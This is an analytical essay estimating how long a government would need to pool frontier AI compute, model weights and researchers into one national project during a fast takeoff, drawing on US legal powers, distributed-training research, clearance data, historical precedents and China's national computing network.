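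The Pentagon may be right, but Trump said he personally convinced the board, which reversed itself in 11 days. The board gave up very little, though, by bringing back a chief executive whom influential people in Silicon Valley also wanted. The same pressure might not make a company hand over most of its computing power, because doing so could destroy its business.

### Orders and bargains

Some companies reach a deal with the government within weeks. The quickest recent example is the chipmaker Intel, which agreed on August 22, 2025, to sell the government a stake of almost 10%, 15 days after Trump demanded its chief executive's resignation. The government paid mostly with grants it had already promised. It got no board seat and did not gain control of the company.

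Cloud companies and AI developers would bargain for different things. A cloud company mainly wants someone to pay the rent, and the Defense Production Act protects it from customers' claims when it obeys an order. If the government matched the existing rent, Amazon or Oracle might comply almost immediately. A developer that lost its chips could lose its customers and fall behind its competitors, so it would have strong reasons to fight the order. Google and Meta are harder cases because they own data centers and develop AI themselves.

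A developer can delay a takeover without openly disobeying. It can take all the time the rules allow to answer an order, ask officials to clarify technical terms, dispute which chips are already committed to other work, or claim that sharing a system would reveal trade secrets. The government may not know enough about the developer's systems to tell a real problem from an excuse. An inventory made before the takeoff would remove some of these ways to delay.

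The government could also offer companies money, protection from antitrust suits, faster permits for power plants, or a say in how the merged project uses its models. The most valuable promise might be a share of the project's future revenue, as Harris and Harris suggested. This share would be hard to price during a takeoff, when a company might be worth almost nothing without its chips and trillions of dollars if it reached superintelligence first. The two sides could haggle for months over which outcome is more likely, so it would be faster to agree on a temporary payment and let a court or panel settle the rest later.

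A project built around OpenAI would need about 4.4 million H100-equivalents from the other four leading developers. Paying for temporary use of that many would cost about $18 billion a month at the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for Colossus 1. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all its Defense Production Act work in fiscal 2027, including minerals and munitions, and that whole amount would cover less than two months. Congress would therefore have to provide money for any long takeover.

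The government may not have to pay owners before taking over their compute. Owners can usually sue for compensation after a lawful taking, and courts are reluctant to stop one when money would make up for the loss. In the steel case, however, the Supreme Court doubted that the companies could recover damages for an unlawful seizure, which made it easier to justify stopping the seizure. Clear authority from Congress would make the order legal and give judges a reason to leave the dispute about money until later.

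Directors might accept an order more readily than a voluntary deal. Investors could sue them for giving away a company's main asset, but the directors could defend themselves more easily if the government had ordered it. Some companies might therefore negotiate the terms privately and then ask for a formal order, which would give the government quick compliance.

### A low and a high estimate

A government could plausibly take anywhere from five weeks to ten months after a jump in AI capability to issue an order that companies obey.

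| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The government learns of the jump | 1 week | 3 months |
| Officials decide and draft the order | 1 week | 2 months |
| Companies comply, or a court stops the order | 3 weeks | 2 months |
| Congress passes a law to replace a blocked order | Not needed | 3 months |
| Total | 5 weeks | 10 months |

The low estimate assumes that companies must report such a jump, that lawyers have already drafted the order, and that the government asks only for computing time and pays for it. Three weeks would cover the 15 working days that companies normally have to answer a priority order. The Defense Production Act would have to be in force, or the cloud companies would have to have signed rated contracts before it lapsed.

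The high estimate combines delays that have happened separately. News of the Medicare breach took three months to reach Australia's prime minister, Truman lost in the Supreme Court after just under two months, and Congress took 11 weeks to pass Wilson's railroad compensation law. The estimate also allows two months for a divided administration to decide. If Congress refused to act, the government might never get a binding order.

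With the 30% loss and 1.5-fold speedup from the earlier example, each month after coercion begins adds 1.6 months to how long a takeoff must last for pooling to break even. Each month spent noticing or drafting adds one month. In total, this stage adds about a month and a half on the low estimate and 13 months on the high estimate. On the high estimate, pooling would come too late in any fast takeoff, even if engineers could combine the chips instantly.

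## How long it takes to combine chips and model weights

Once a company obeys an order, its model weights could reach the new project within an hour. Gaining access to its chips could take two weeks if the project only borrows time on them, or two years if the project needs a new site.

### Copying the weights

Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes two bytes. The file is then 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 53 minutes. At 400 gigabits per second, the copy takes 80 seconds.

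A project that wanted to continue training the model would have to transfer more than the weights. Common training methods also keep a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages that guide its next change. These take about 12 more bytes per parameter, or 24 terabytes in total, which adds five hours and 20 minutes to the transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

Getting the copy to work takes longer. The weights don't include the software that splits the model among chips, schedules its tasks and recovers when a machine fails. Developers tune this software for particular chips and networks. A model that does research also needs tools for running code and a monitoring system that can stop it. The engineers who normally operate the model know which settings are fragile and which error messages matter. Without their help, the new project would have to learn this by trial and error.

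Each additional copy also gives spies another place to steal the weights from. Even a government computer may not have the right protections at first. Lux, a new AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, opened with the Energy Department's "moderate" security controls. OLCF, the facility that operates it, plans to add the stricter controls required for data covered by US arms-export rules but has not yet done so.

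### Reassigning computing time

The fastest way to pool chips is to leave them where they are and give the project time on them. The delay is then mostly administrative, since the new users need accounts, security approval and software that runs on the host's machines.

Early in the Covid pandemic, the US government helped set up a similar pool of supercomputer time for research on the virus. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), written by some of the organizers, describes how it was formed. IBM and other supercomputer owners began discussing the idea on March 11 and 12, 2020. Darío Gil, then the head of IBM Research, took it to the White House on March 17, and the government announced the consortium on March 22. The first research team applied on March 24 and started work two days later, about two weeks after the first discussions.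 A timeline from the US National Science Foundation shows 50 active projects by May 15.

The organizers moved this fast partly because they matched each research project with a host machine instead of trying to combine the computers. They used an application system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. The hosts' approval procedures typically took only a day or two, though the organizers had expected them to be slow. Members signed no formal agreement with one another and offered their machines for free. A company that had to give up most of its chips to a rival would be much less cooperative, so the two weeks are better evidence of how long the technical work takes than of how long the whole process would take.

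Gil now directs the Genesis Mission, a government program that has taken much longer. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 24, 2025) compared the program to the Manhattan Project. It required the Energy Department to build a single platform to combine scientific data, AI models and computing from national laboratories, other agencies and companies.

The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and the White House another 30 to coordinate an expanded list, which put the second deadline at February 22, 2026. The department released 26 challenges in February, according to Skinner (2026), so this step was roughly on time. The department also had 90 days to identify available computing resources, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review automated laboratories. The order didn't require it to publish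 the results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it met those deadlines.

The department had until August 21, 270 days after the order, to "seek to demonstrate" an initial version of the platform that worked for at least one challenge. It showed a demo video on July 22, a month early, though FedScoop (2026) reported that this followed several delays and false starts. About 278 research teams were due to get access, but the program's first new supercomputer wasn't yet ready for them.

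A shared platform requires common rules as well as machines. Department of Energy (2026) slides from March, four months after the order, show that experts were still working out a plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. The department already owned the laboratories involved, and rival companies would have even less in common.

Genesis is a long-term science program with no power to take companies' chips, and it has had little money relative to its ambitions. Gil called it "limited by funding" in an interview (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Industry partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, worth only two months' rent for Colossus 1 at the price Anthropic agreed to pay. An emergency project would presumably have more money and urgency. It could also save months by sending work to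 existing systems, as the Covid consortium did, before trying to build a common platform.

### Running copies at many sites

A project can use scattered chips most easily by running separate copies of a finished model at each site. Each of Lux's chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them could hold the weights of the two-trillion-parameter model. Because Lux groups its chips in eights, each copy would take two groups, leaving about 600 gigabytes for the tasks in progress. Lux's roughly 500 groups could therefore run about 250 copies, and each copy could work on many tasks at once.

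Each copy would need fast connections among its own 16 chips, but the copies could exchange code, instructions and results over ordinary links. If one data center went offline, the others could keep working. Automated researchers are therefore much better suited to scattered chips than a single large training run is.

The main bottleneck is getting the model to run efficiently on each site's chips. In the best documented case, Anthropic took one or two months to start running its models on more than 220,000 chips at Colossus 1. Anthropic already had experience with Nvidia's chips and engineers who knew the model. A project without either would probably take longer.

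Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments. Many experiments are small enough to fit at one site, so a pooled project could run hundreds of them in parallel across the country. But the project would eventually want to combine what it had learned in a large new model, and scattered chips are a bigger problem for training that model.

### Training one model across sites

In the usual method of training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different data. After each step, they combine their updates so that all the copies stay identical. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, this method depends on fast links with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. A pool put together in a hurry from five companies might meet none of these conditions.

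An update for a two-trillion-parameter model can be as large as the model's weights, so exchanging one over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take as long as copying the weights, about 53 minutes. If a training run exchanged updates at each of 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about ten years. Finishing each exchange in ten seconds would require a link of 3.2 terabits per second.

Large companies are buying such links. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers. *GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, calls dedicated links impractical because they cost too much and are idle much of the time. Those objections would matter less to a government during a takeoff, but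 the takeoff could end before anyone finished laying new fiber.

Engineers can also arrange the work so that the distance between chips matters less. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster so large that it has to occupy several neighboring buildings. The cluster keeps each copy of the model within one building because the chips running a copy have to communicate with little delay. It uses the slower links between buildings only to combine the copies' updates.

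Another solution is to combine updates less often. If the sites in the example trained separately for 500 steps at a time, they would need only 200 exchanges, which would take about a week over the 10-gigabit link. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

Google DeepMind has developed this approach since 2023 under the name DiLoCo. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) introduced a version in which the sites don't have to stay synchronized. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth across eight data centers, compared with 198 for the usual method. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent chip failures, the new version kept 88% of its training efficiency, while the usual method kept 27%.

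These results make quick pooling more plausible, but DeepMind's test was small. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for resilient AI model training* reports that DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across several regions. The model in the example is more than 160 times larger. DeepMind also tested the method on Google's own chips and network, after working on it for more than two years.

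Networks owned by different companies are harder to connect. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) says that training across many institutions is complicated by firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls. *ScaleAcross* (2026) says that a common system for fast communication between chips doesn't naturally extend to long-distance networks, and that operators need ways to move work between sites and keep different users' work separate. A government could order companies to open their firewalls, but engineers would still have to make the systems compatible without exposing them to attack.

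A government might avoid much of this by clearing other customers out of one region. Companies that rent chips often can't get a large enough block in one place, which *CrossPipe* (2025) gives as a reason to train across regions. A project with legal priority could get a larger block than any ordinary customer, so it might start a big training run at one site while engineers connected the others.

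In the longer term, a very large training run could use sites across the whole country. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try this. But in December 2025, its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* noted that Microsoft, Google and others were already building linked gigawatt-scale data centers. A project that took over one company's linked sites would start with most of the network in place.

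### Different makes of chip

American AI companies use chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, among others, and Chinese companies also use Huawei's. Each manufacturer has its own software for turning a model's calculations into instructions for its chips. Engineers can often get a model to run on a different chip fairly quickly, but it may run slowly until they rewrite the most heavily used parts of the code. They also have to check that small differences in how the chips do arithmetic don't spoil the results.

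Mixing chips can also slow training, because every chip has to wait for the slowest at each step. Google's TPUv7s are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s, so if a project gave both the same amount of work, the TPUs could sit idle for more than half of each step. The project could give the TPUs more work, but engineers would have to find the right split, which would change with the model and the network.

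DeepMind's new method can mix two generations of Google's chips in one run. This is much easier than mixing Google's chips with Nvidia's, since the two generations share a manufacturer and most of their software.

Some developers have already done much of the work of adapting their models to different chips. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a national project that started with Anthropic's software could use a large part of the American stock of AI chips relatively soon. Developers rarely publish how long it takes to adapt a model to a new type of chip. It seems plausible that the adaptation takes a few weeks for running a finished model and several months for training a new one.

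The project could also keep each model on the chips it already uses. Google's models could work on the project's research questions in Google's data centers while Claude did the same in Amazon's. The project would get less from the chips that ran weaker models, but it could use all the chips from the first day.

### Moving chips

Moving chips is rarely worthwhile, because they can't be used in transit and need a prepared building when they arrive. Twitter's move out of a Sacramento data center shows how quickly a determined owner can do it. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the company's managers wanted six to nine months. Musk gave them 90 days, then lost patience and started unplugging servers himself just before Christmas 2022. He and a small crew moved more than 700 racks in three days, compared with the site's previous record of 30 in a month. Twitter's staff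 handled the rest in January.

The service was unstable for the next two months. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake and said nobody had told him about 70,000 places in Twitter's code that referred specifically to Sacramento. The physical move took days, but engineers were still repairing the software months later. An AI project would face a similar risk if its software depended on the layout of the old data center.

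Suppose a government wanted to move 100,000 modern Nvidia chips, which would fill about 1,390 racks at 72 chips per rack. At the pace of Musk's crew, the racks could leave the old building in six days. But the racks are liquid-cooled, so technicians would have to drain and disconnect them, then test them for leaks after the move. Each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the new building would need strong floors and at least 167 megawatts of spare power. That is about 70% of what OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, used in late 2025.

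Few buildings have that much power and cooling available but no chips. A company that owned one would normally be about to fill it, in which case a government could send newly made chips there and leave the old ones running. Moving the old chips would also achieve fairly little, because the whole shipment would be equivalent to 250,000 H100s (about 2.5 per chip), or 4% of what the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025.

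### Building new sites

The fastest well-known data center construction project is Colossus 1, which xAI, now part of SpaceX, built in 2024. Berg and Ho note that it took just over four months, when 16 months would usually be very impressive for a similar project. xAI started with an empty factory, so it didn't have to build the shell, and it brought in gas turbines to supplement the local electricity supply.

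A government that matched this speed could finish a new site within a fast takeoff, but one such site would add little compute. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s, less than 2% of what the five developers had at the end of 2025. Larger sites take longer, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

The government's own record is slower, even for a small machine. Lux has just over 4,000 chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and half of its time goes to Genesis. In October 2025 the Department of Energy expected to have Lux running early the next year, a pace described as "record speeds" in FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge* (2025). But in July 2026 AMD, which makes Lux's chips, expected the first funded projects to start only in October. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET*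 (2026) still counts bringing Lux online in less than a year as a success.

Taking over a private site that is almost finished would be much faster than starting a new one. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continues, the largest site will have about 80% more capacity in six months and more than three times today's capacity in a year. During a takeoff, the project could therefore get a lot of new compute in one place without starting construction, if it had a claim on the sites that were about to open.

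### Pooling in stages

The estimates below count time from when the owners comply. The figures for training across linked sites are the least certain, because nobody has publicly combined rival companies' networks for this purpose.

| Method | Main bottleneck | Plausible time |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigning computing time | Accounts, vetting and software | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| Running copies at many sites | Adapting the model to different chips | 1 to 3 months |
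| Training across linked sites | Network capacity and compatible software | 3 to 12 months, or longer if new fiber is needed |
| Moving chips | Power and cooling at the destination | 1 to 9 months |
| Building a new site | Construction and electricity | 4 months to 2 years |

A project can use the faster methods while it works on the slower ones, so it gains from pooling sooner. The earlier example of a six-month consolidation assumed that the leading project lost 30% of its progress for all six months and gained nothing until the end. Suppose instead that the companies have already complied and the project loses 30% only in the first month, while it takes over computing time. It then runs 1.3 times as fast until engineers finish linking the sites in month six, and 1.5 times as fast after that, as in the earlier example.

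In a 12-month takeoff, the staged project makes 16.2 months' worth of progress, compared with 13.2 in the earlier example. In an eight-month takeoff, it makes 10.2, compared with 7.2. The break-even point falls from 9.6 months to two months.

The speedups are guesses, and the engineers who link the sites would have less time for research. But the result doesn't depend on linking the sites, because the project breaks even four months before the linked sites are ready. If scattered chips sped up research by only 10% in the meantime, the project would break even at four months.

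## How long it takes to bring researchers into one project

A government that controls the chips still needs people who can do AI research with them. It can't make those people stay or work hard, and much of what they know isn't written down. If the project is secret, they also need security clearances, which some can't get.

### Unwritten knowledge

AI research has no reliable recipe. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody understands, and ordinary training runs that underperform until researchers investigate why. Researchers who have worked on many such runs learn which ideas are worth testing with scarce computing time. A government could copy all of a company's code and documents and still lack that judgment.

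Some of this knowledge is also hard to use elsewhere. Any developer can use new chips, but an improvement that one company designed for its own type of model may not suit a competitor's. A researcher from Google DeepMind who joined a project built around Claude would probably need weeks to learn the new system, and would take up time from the project's engineers while learning it.

Researchers can leave easily. California doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich enough to stop working, so more money may not persuade them to join a project they object to.

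### Clearances and citizenship

A contractor's employee waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Opening the case takes 20 days, investigating the person takes 97 and making a decision takes 126. A clearance at the lower Secret level takes 197 days. A project that kept researchers out until they had Top Secret clearances would lose eight months, most of a fast takeoff.

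Officials can let people start work before a final vetting decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80% of workers start this way, after quicker checks of their forms, fingerprints and most important records. But only about half of the agencies supplied data, and many of these jobs are much less sensitive than handling the weights of a frontier model. The government's target for late 2028 is to make the preliminary decision that lets people start within 45 days for most high-risk jobs. People who already have a clearance can transfer within the Defense Department in about two days, so clearing a few hundred key researchers before a takeoff would remove most of the delay.

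Citizenship is a harder problem, because the US normally gives clearances only to citizens. A foreigner with rare expertise can get limited access to specific classified information, but not to anything classified Top Secret.

No public count shows how many frontier researchers are foreign nationals, but the share is clearly large. City Journal describes a leaked 2025 roster of Meta's superintelligence unit, on which 33 of 44 members were foreign-born and 21 were Chinese. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta first named to the unit were immigrants. Some may have become US citizens, so the share of foreign nationals is probably lower than these figures suggest. But non-citizens also earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare.

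A project that excluded foreigners could lose a large part of its best staff on the first day and drive them to other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that top Chinese-origin researchers already in the US had mostly stayed, but more of China's talented researchers seemed to be choosing not to come. jhallard suspects that threatening researchers' visas might do more damage than seizing a company's chips or data.

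### How coercion could backfire

jhallard's thought experiment follows one company, modeled on Anthropic, as the government puts more and more pressure on it. The government first gets an existing model on its own terms, but the model is out of date within a few months. It then gets the newest model, which refuses some military requests, and forces the company to train a version that doesn't.

The staff comply, but they stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, which delays the new version. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers. Their managers have to reorganize several teams, which slows work unrelated to the government.

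Once investors lose confidence, the company can no longer pay for the computing it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work. Clearance rules divide the staff into people who can and can't discuss that work. Competitors hire away unhappy employees, customers follow, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

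These events are invented. The early ones are plausible even in a fast takeoff, because people can slow down or resign within days. The later ones depend on fundraising and contract renewals, which would probably take a year or more.

The story also assumes that the government coerces one company while its competitors can still hire its researchers. If the government took over all the leading developers at once, a researcher who quit would have no comparable American employer to join. That should reduce departures, but people could still retire, move abroad or do as little work as possible.

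### Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project shows how quickly a government can gather willing scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, approved Los Alamos, New Mexico, as the site of its weapons laboratory on November 25, 1942. Scientists began arriving in March 1943, and the laboratory opened in April and ran its first nuclear physics experiment in July. It tested its first bomb 27 months after opening, on July 16, 1945.

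Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, sometimes recruited whole groups. A Princeton team whose project had just ended moved to New Mexico almost intact. Groves wanted to make the scientists army officers, but dropped the idea after leading physicists objected.

Groves also didn't let vetting delay the work. Oppenheimer had been running the laboratory for months when Groves ordered security officers to clear him in July 1943. Enrico Fermi worked on the bomb while still an Italian citizen. This approach also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and gave the design to the Soviet Union.

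Los Alamos opened five months after its site was chosen, a delay that would be tolerable in a takeoff lasting nearly a year. But its scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and nobody was offering them huge salaries to work elsewhere. Many AI researchers would move to a remote base only if they were equally convinced of the danger.

Los Alamos could change direction quickly once its staff were together. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that its main plutonium bomb design wouldn't work, and Oppenheimer reorganized the staff around another design within weeks. A government that brought AI researchers together before a takeoff might be able to redirect them as quickly.

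### OpenAI in November 2023

Nearly all of a company's staff can agree to move over a weekend. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed the decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within days.

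Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the company's lawyers had needed only 24 hours to set up a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft expected the move to cost nearly $25 billion, or about $32 million per person if that covered all 770 employees.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible, according to California Insider. The same solidarity might lead most staff to follow Altman and other leaders into a national project if those leaders supported it, or lead the staff to resist together if officials replaced them.

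The weekend is weak evidence of how long a merger takes, because nobody moved. Microsoft also already supplied OpenAI's computing, and it promised that the team would stay together under its own leaders. People who agreed to that might not agree to work under a competitor's managers.

### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

Meta had to get a new team working together. After its Llama 4 model disappointed in April 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion that June on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta offered some of its rivals' researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

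Meta's first competitive model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), an outside test, scored it 52 on an index of AI capability, behind only three rival models. The best version of Llama 4 had scored 18. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its software and training methods. Fortune (2026) reported that the upheaval left employees feeling "whiplashed". Meta added another AI unit in March, before the model was released.

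Meta is close behind the frontier in late 2026. In October it released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full, which Wang called "true frontier models" in an interview with Fried (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On a new, harder version of Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Google's best model scored 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Muse Wonder scored 44, two points below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Muse Wonder Full beat every other model on one of the index's nine tests.

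jhallard, writing before Muse Spark, used Meta as an example of a company that had bought top researchers and still not caught up. That judgment now looks too harsh, but ten months would be a long time in a fast takeoff, and Meta's recruits had all chosen to come. On the other hand, Meta was replacing methods that had failed. A national project could keep the leading company's methods and its existing team, and so avoid most of that delay.

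### Fewer people to persuade

Automation could make staff less of an obstacle as a takeoff proceeds. jhallard contrasts a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research. The government has many ways to pressure executives and long experience managing defense contractors that work like the second company. It might therefore gain control more easily if it waited until AI did most of the research.

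AI systems that do research also leave better records than human researchers do. Their instructions, code and notes are stored as text, so a new project could copy much of what they had learned. A project with more chips can also run more of these systems without recruiting anyone.

But the people who remain could become more valuable before they become unnecessary. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks and people do the rest. A hundred people can then do the work of a thousand, but if 20 of them leave, the project loses a fifth of its research labor. Automation makes it easier to win over everyone the project needs, but the project loses more research each time someone refuses. jhallard thinks the last 50 people in the building might keep their leverage indefinitely.

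Epoch AI's test of research taste suggests that researchers with good judgment still matter, for their ideas and for checking the models' work. A government would probably still need them at the start of a takeoff, and it would need them most during the months when pooling causes the most disruption.

The government could reduce the disruption of merging research teams by pooling chips first and leaving the leading company's team alone. Researchers from other companies could keep running their own models or join later, once they had clearances. If AI took over their work in the meantime, many of them would never have to move.

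### The working time lost

Merging staff could cost the leading project anywhere from about ten days to five months of normal progress.

| How the staff merge | Length of disruption | Progress lost meanwhile | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading team stays together and others join gradually | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| Several companies' teams merge and reorganize | 6 months | 30% | 1.8 months |
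| Officials form a new team from unwilling companies | 10 months | 50% | 5 months |

Two months allows time for preliminary vetting. Six months is a reasonable middle case because Los Alamos took five months to open and eight to run its first experiment. Ten months matches Meta's record. The percentages are guesses. If research speed rises with the square root of labor, they correspond to losing roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of the project's research labor to departures, distraction and time spent learning new systems.

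Merging staff can overlap with pooling chips, but it delays the benefit. In the earlier example of pooling in stages, the project lost 30% of its progress only in the first month and broke even after two. If staff problems instead slow it by 30% for the first six months, it runs at only 91% of its normal speed from the second month through the sixth, even with the 1.3-fold speedup from the extra chips, and breaks even after 7.5 months.

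Permanent departures would be worse than a delay. If half the research labor never returned, the square-root relationship implies that a speedup of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.06, and pooling would hardly be worthwhile.

The evidence for these estimates is weak. Los Alamos brought together willing scientists in wartime, OpenAI's employees never moved, and Meta spent enormous sums to hire people who chose to join. Nobody has measured how much research slows when a government merges rival AI companies, so the estimated losses could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

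## How quickly China and other lagging states have pooled compute

China's record on pooling compute is mixed so far, though many people expect it to move faster than the United States because its government can give companies orders that an American president can't. After more than four years of work on a national computing network, officials can monitor most of the country's AI chips but can't yet move work freely among them. They have acted more forcefully in chipmaking, where they have far fewer companies to deal with.

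### The national computing network

The network began as a program called "East Data, West Computing", which China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* traces to 2020. It is meant to send computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with more land and cheaper energy. The government approved eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters in early 2022, according to China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022).

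Local governments and investors then built data centers without checking that anyone wanted to use them. In July 2025 Reuters (2025) cited four sources who thought only 20–30% of the capacity was in use. Over 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The national planning agency had begun reviewing the whole sector and had barred local governments from small computing projects.

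Idle chips should be the easiest to pool, because nobody has to give them up. But many of the data centers that hold them are remote and use a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which engineers struggle to combine into one service.

The program also missed a speed target. Data was supposed to cross the network in 20 milliseconds or less by 2025, but many western sites were still slower. Such delays matter a lot for financial trading but much less for AI research. An official who works on the network's standards told Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, that training large models can wait while urgent tasks go first. The incompatible chips are a bigger problem for a national AI project.

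In May 2025 China's industry ministry set new deadlines of 2026 for common standards and 2028 for a fully connected network of public computing (CGTN, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*, 2025). The standards seem roughly on time, since a national committee had released nine technical documents by June 2026.

CGTN (2026) reported that China had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, with 1.37 million connected to a national monitoring platform. An H100 provides about one petaflop at the precision used in these figures, so the total is equivalent to roughly 1.9 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's independent estimate of 1.8 million for the chips inside China. The monitored part is equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, somewhat less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

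Monitoring a chip is much easier than controlling it. Gao Wen directs the laboratory that runs a test platform for the network. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), he expects the network to start sharing tasks within companies or between firms that agree to cooperate over the next five years. He says moving work among many providers without users noticing could take one or two decades.

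| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 2020 |
| Approval of the hubs and clusters | Early 2022 |
| Target of 20 milliseconds | 2025, missed at many sites |
| Monitoring of about 72% of AI capacity | March 2026 |
| Connected network of public computing | 2028 (target) |
| Task-sharing among selected companies | By about 2031 (forecast) |
| Seamless use across providers | 2036 to 2046 (forecast) |

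Pooling that took this long would be useless to an AI project even in most slow takeoffs, but Gao is describing a public utility that serves millions of customers. A national project would be a single customer, and it could start with the largest sites and ignore the rest. The timetable is better evidence that state power doesn't make incompatible systems work together than of how long an emergency effort would take.

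In an emergency, the monitoring platform would make it harder for companies to hide spare capacity, because it gives officials current information about where chips are and how busy they are. The eight hubs hold more than 80% of the country's AI capacity, so officials would have fewer places to deal with. The US has no national system of this kind.

The state may also come to run more data centers itself. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected computing hubs, with state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom operating most of them. The government wouldn't have to bargain with Alibaba or Tencent to use hubs that its own firms operate. But the plan isn't new. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that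 officials had already projected the same total in January 2025. That total works out to $59 billion a year, only about a fifth of what the largest American cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

### Rationing chips at the factory

Beijing has moved closer to real pooling by steering the supply of new chips. *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, November 2025) reported that shortages were so acute that the government had begun intervening in how the chipmaker SMIC's output was distributed. Officials were trying to put Huawei first, according to people familiar with the matter.

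This is an efficient way to concentrate compute, because officials deal with only one manufacturer and don't have to take working machines from anyone. But it is slow, because a project gets new chips only as fast as SMIC can make them. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) cites Saif Khan, a former American official, who thought even five times China's estimated output would not meet the country's needs.

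Putting Huawei first also doesn't pool compute in a single AI project. Many other organizations use Huawei's chips, so the chips made from its share of SMIC's output can end up scattered across the country. DeepSeek reportedly had to delay a model in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips. A government trying to concentrate compute for frontier research would presumably have made sure that DeepSeek or one of its rivals had plenty.

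### The effort to make chipmaking machines

China has a secret, centrally directed project, but it is for making chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a six-year government effort to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the kind that only ASML sells. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers. Former ASML staff work under false names in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Members of Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and those with sensitive tasks have limited phone access.

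So China can gather scarce experts and make them accept conditions that many American AI researchers would refuse. It paid for some of this cooperation with signing bonuses that started at about $420,000. Many of the recruits had also recently retired from ASML, so they had less to lose professionally than a mid-career researcher would.

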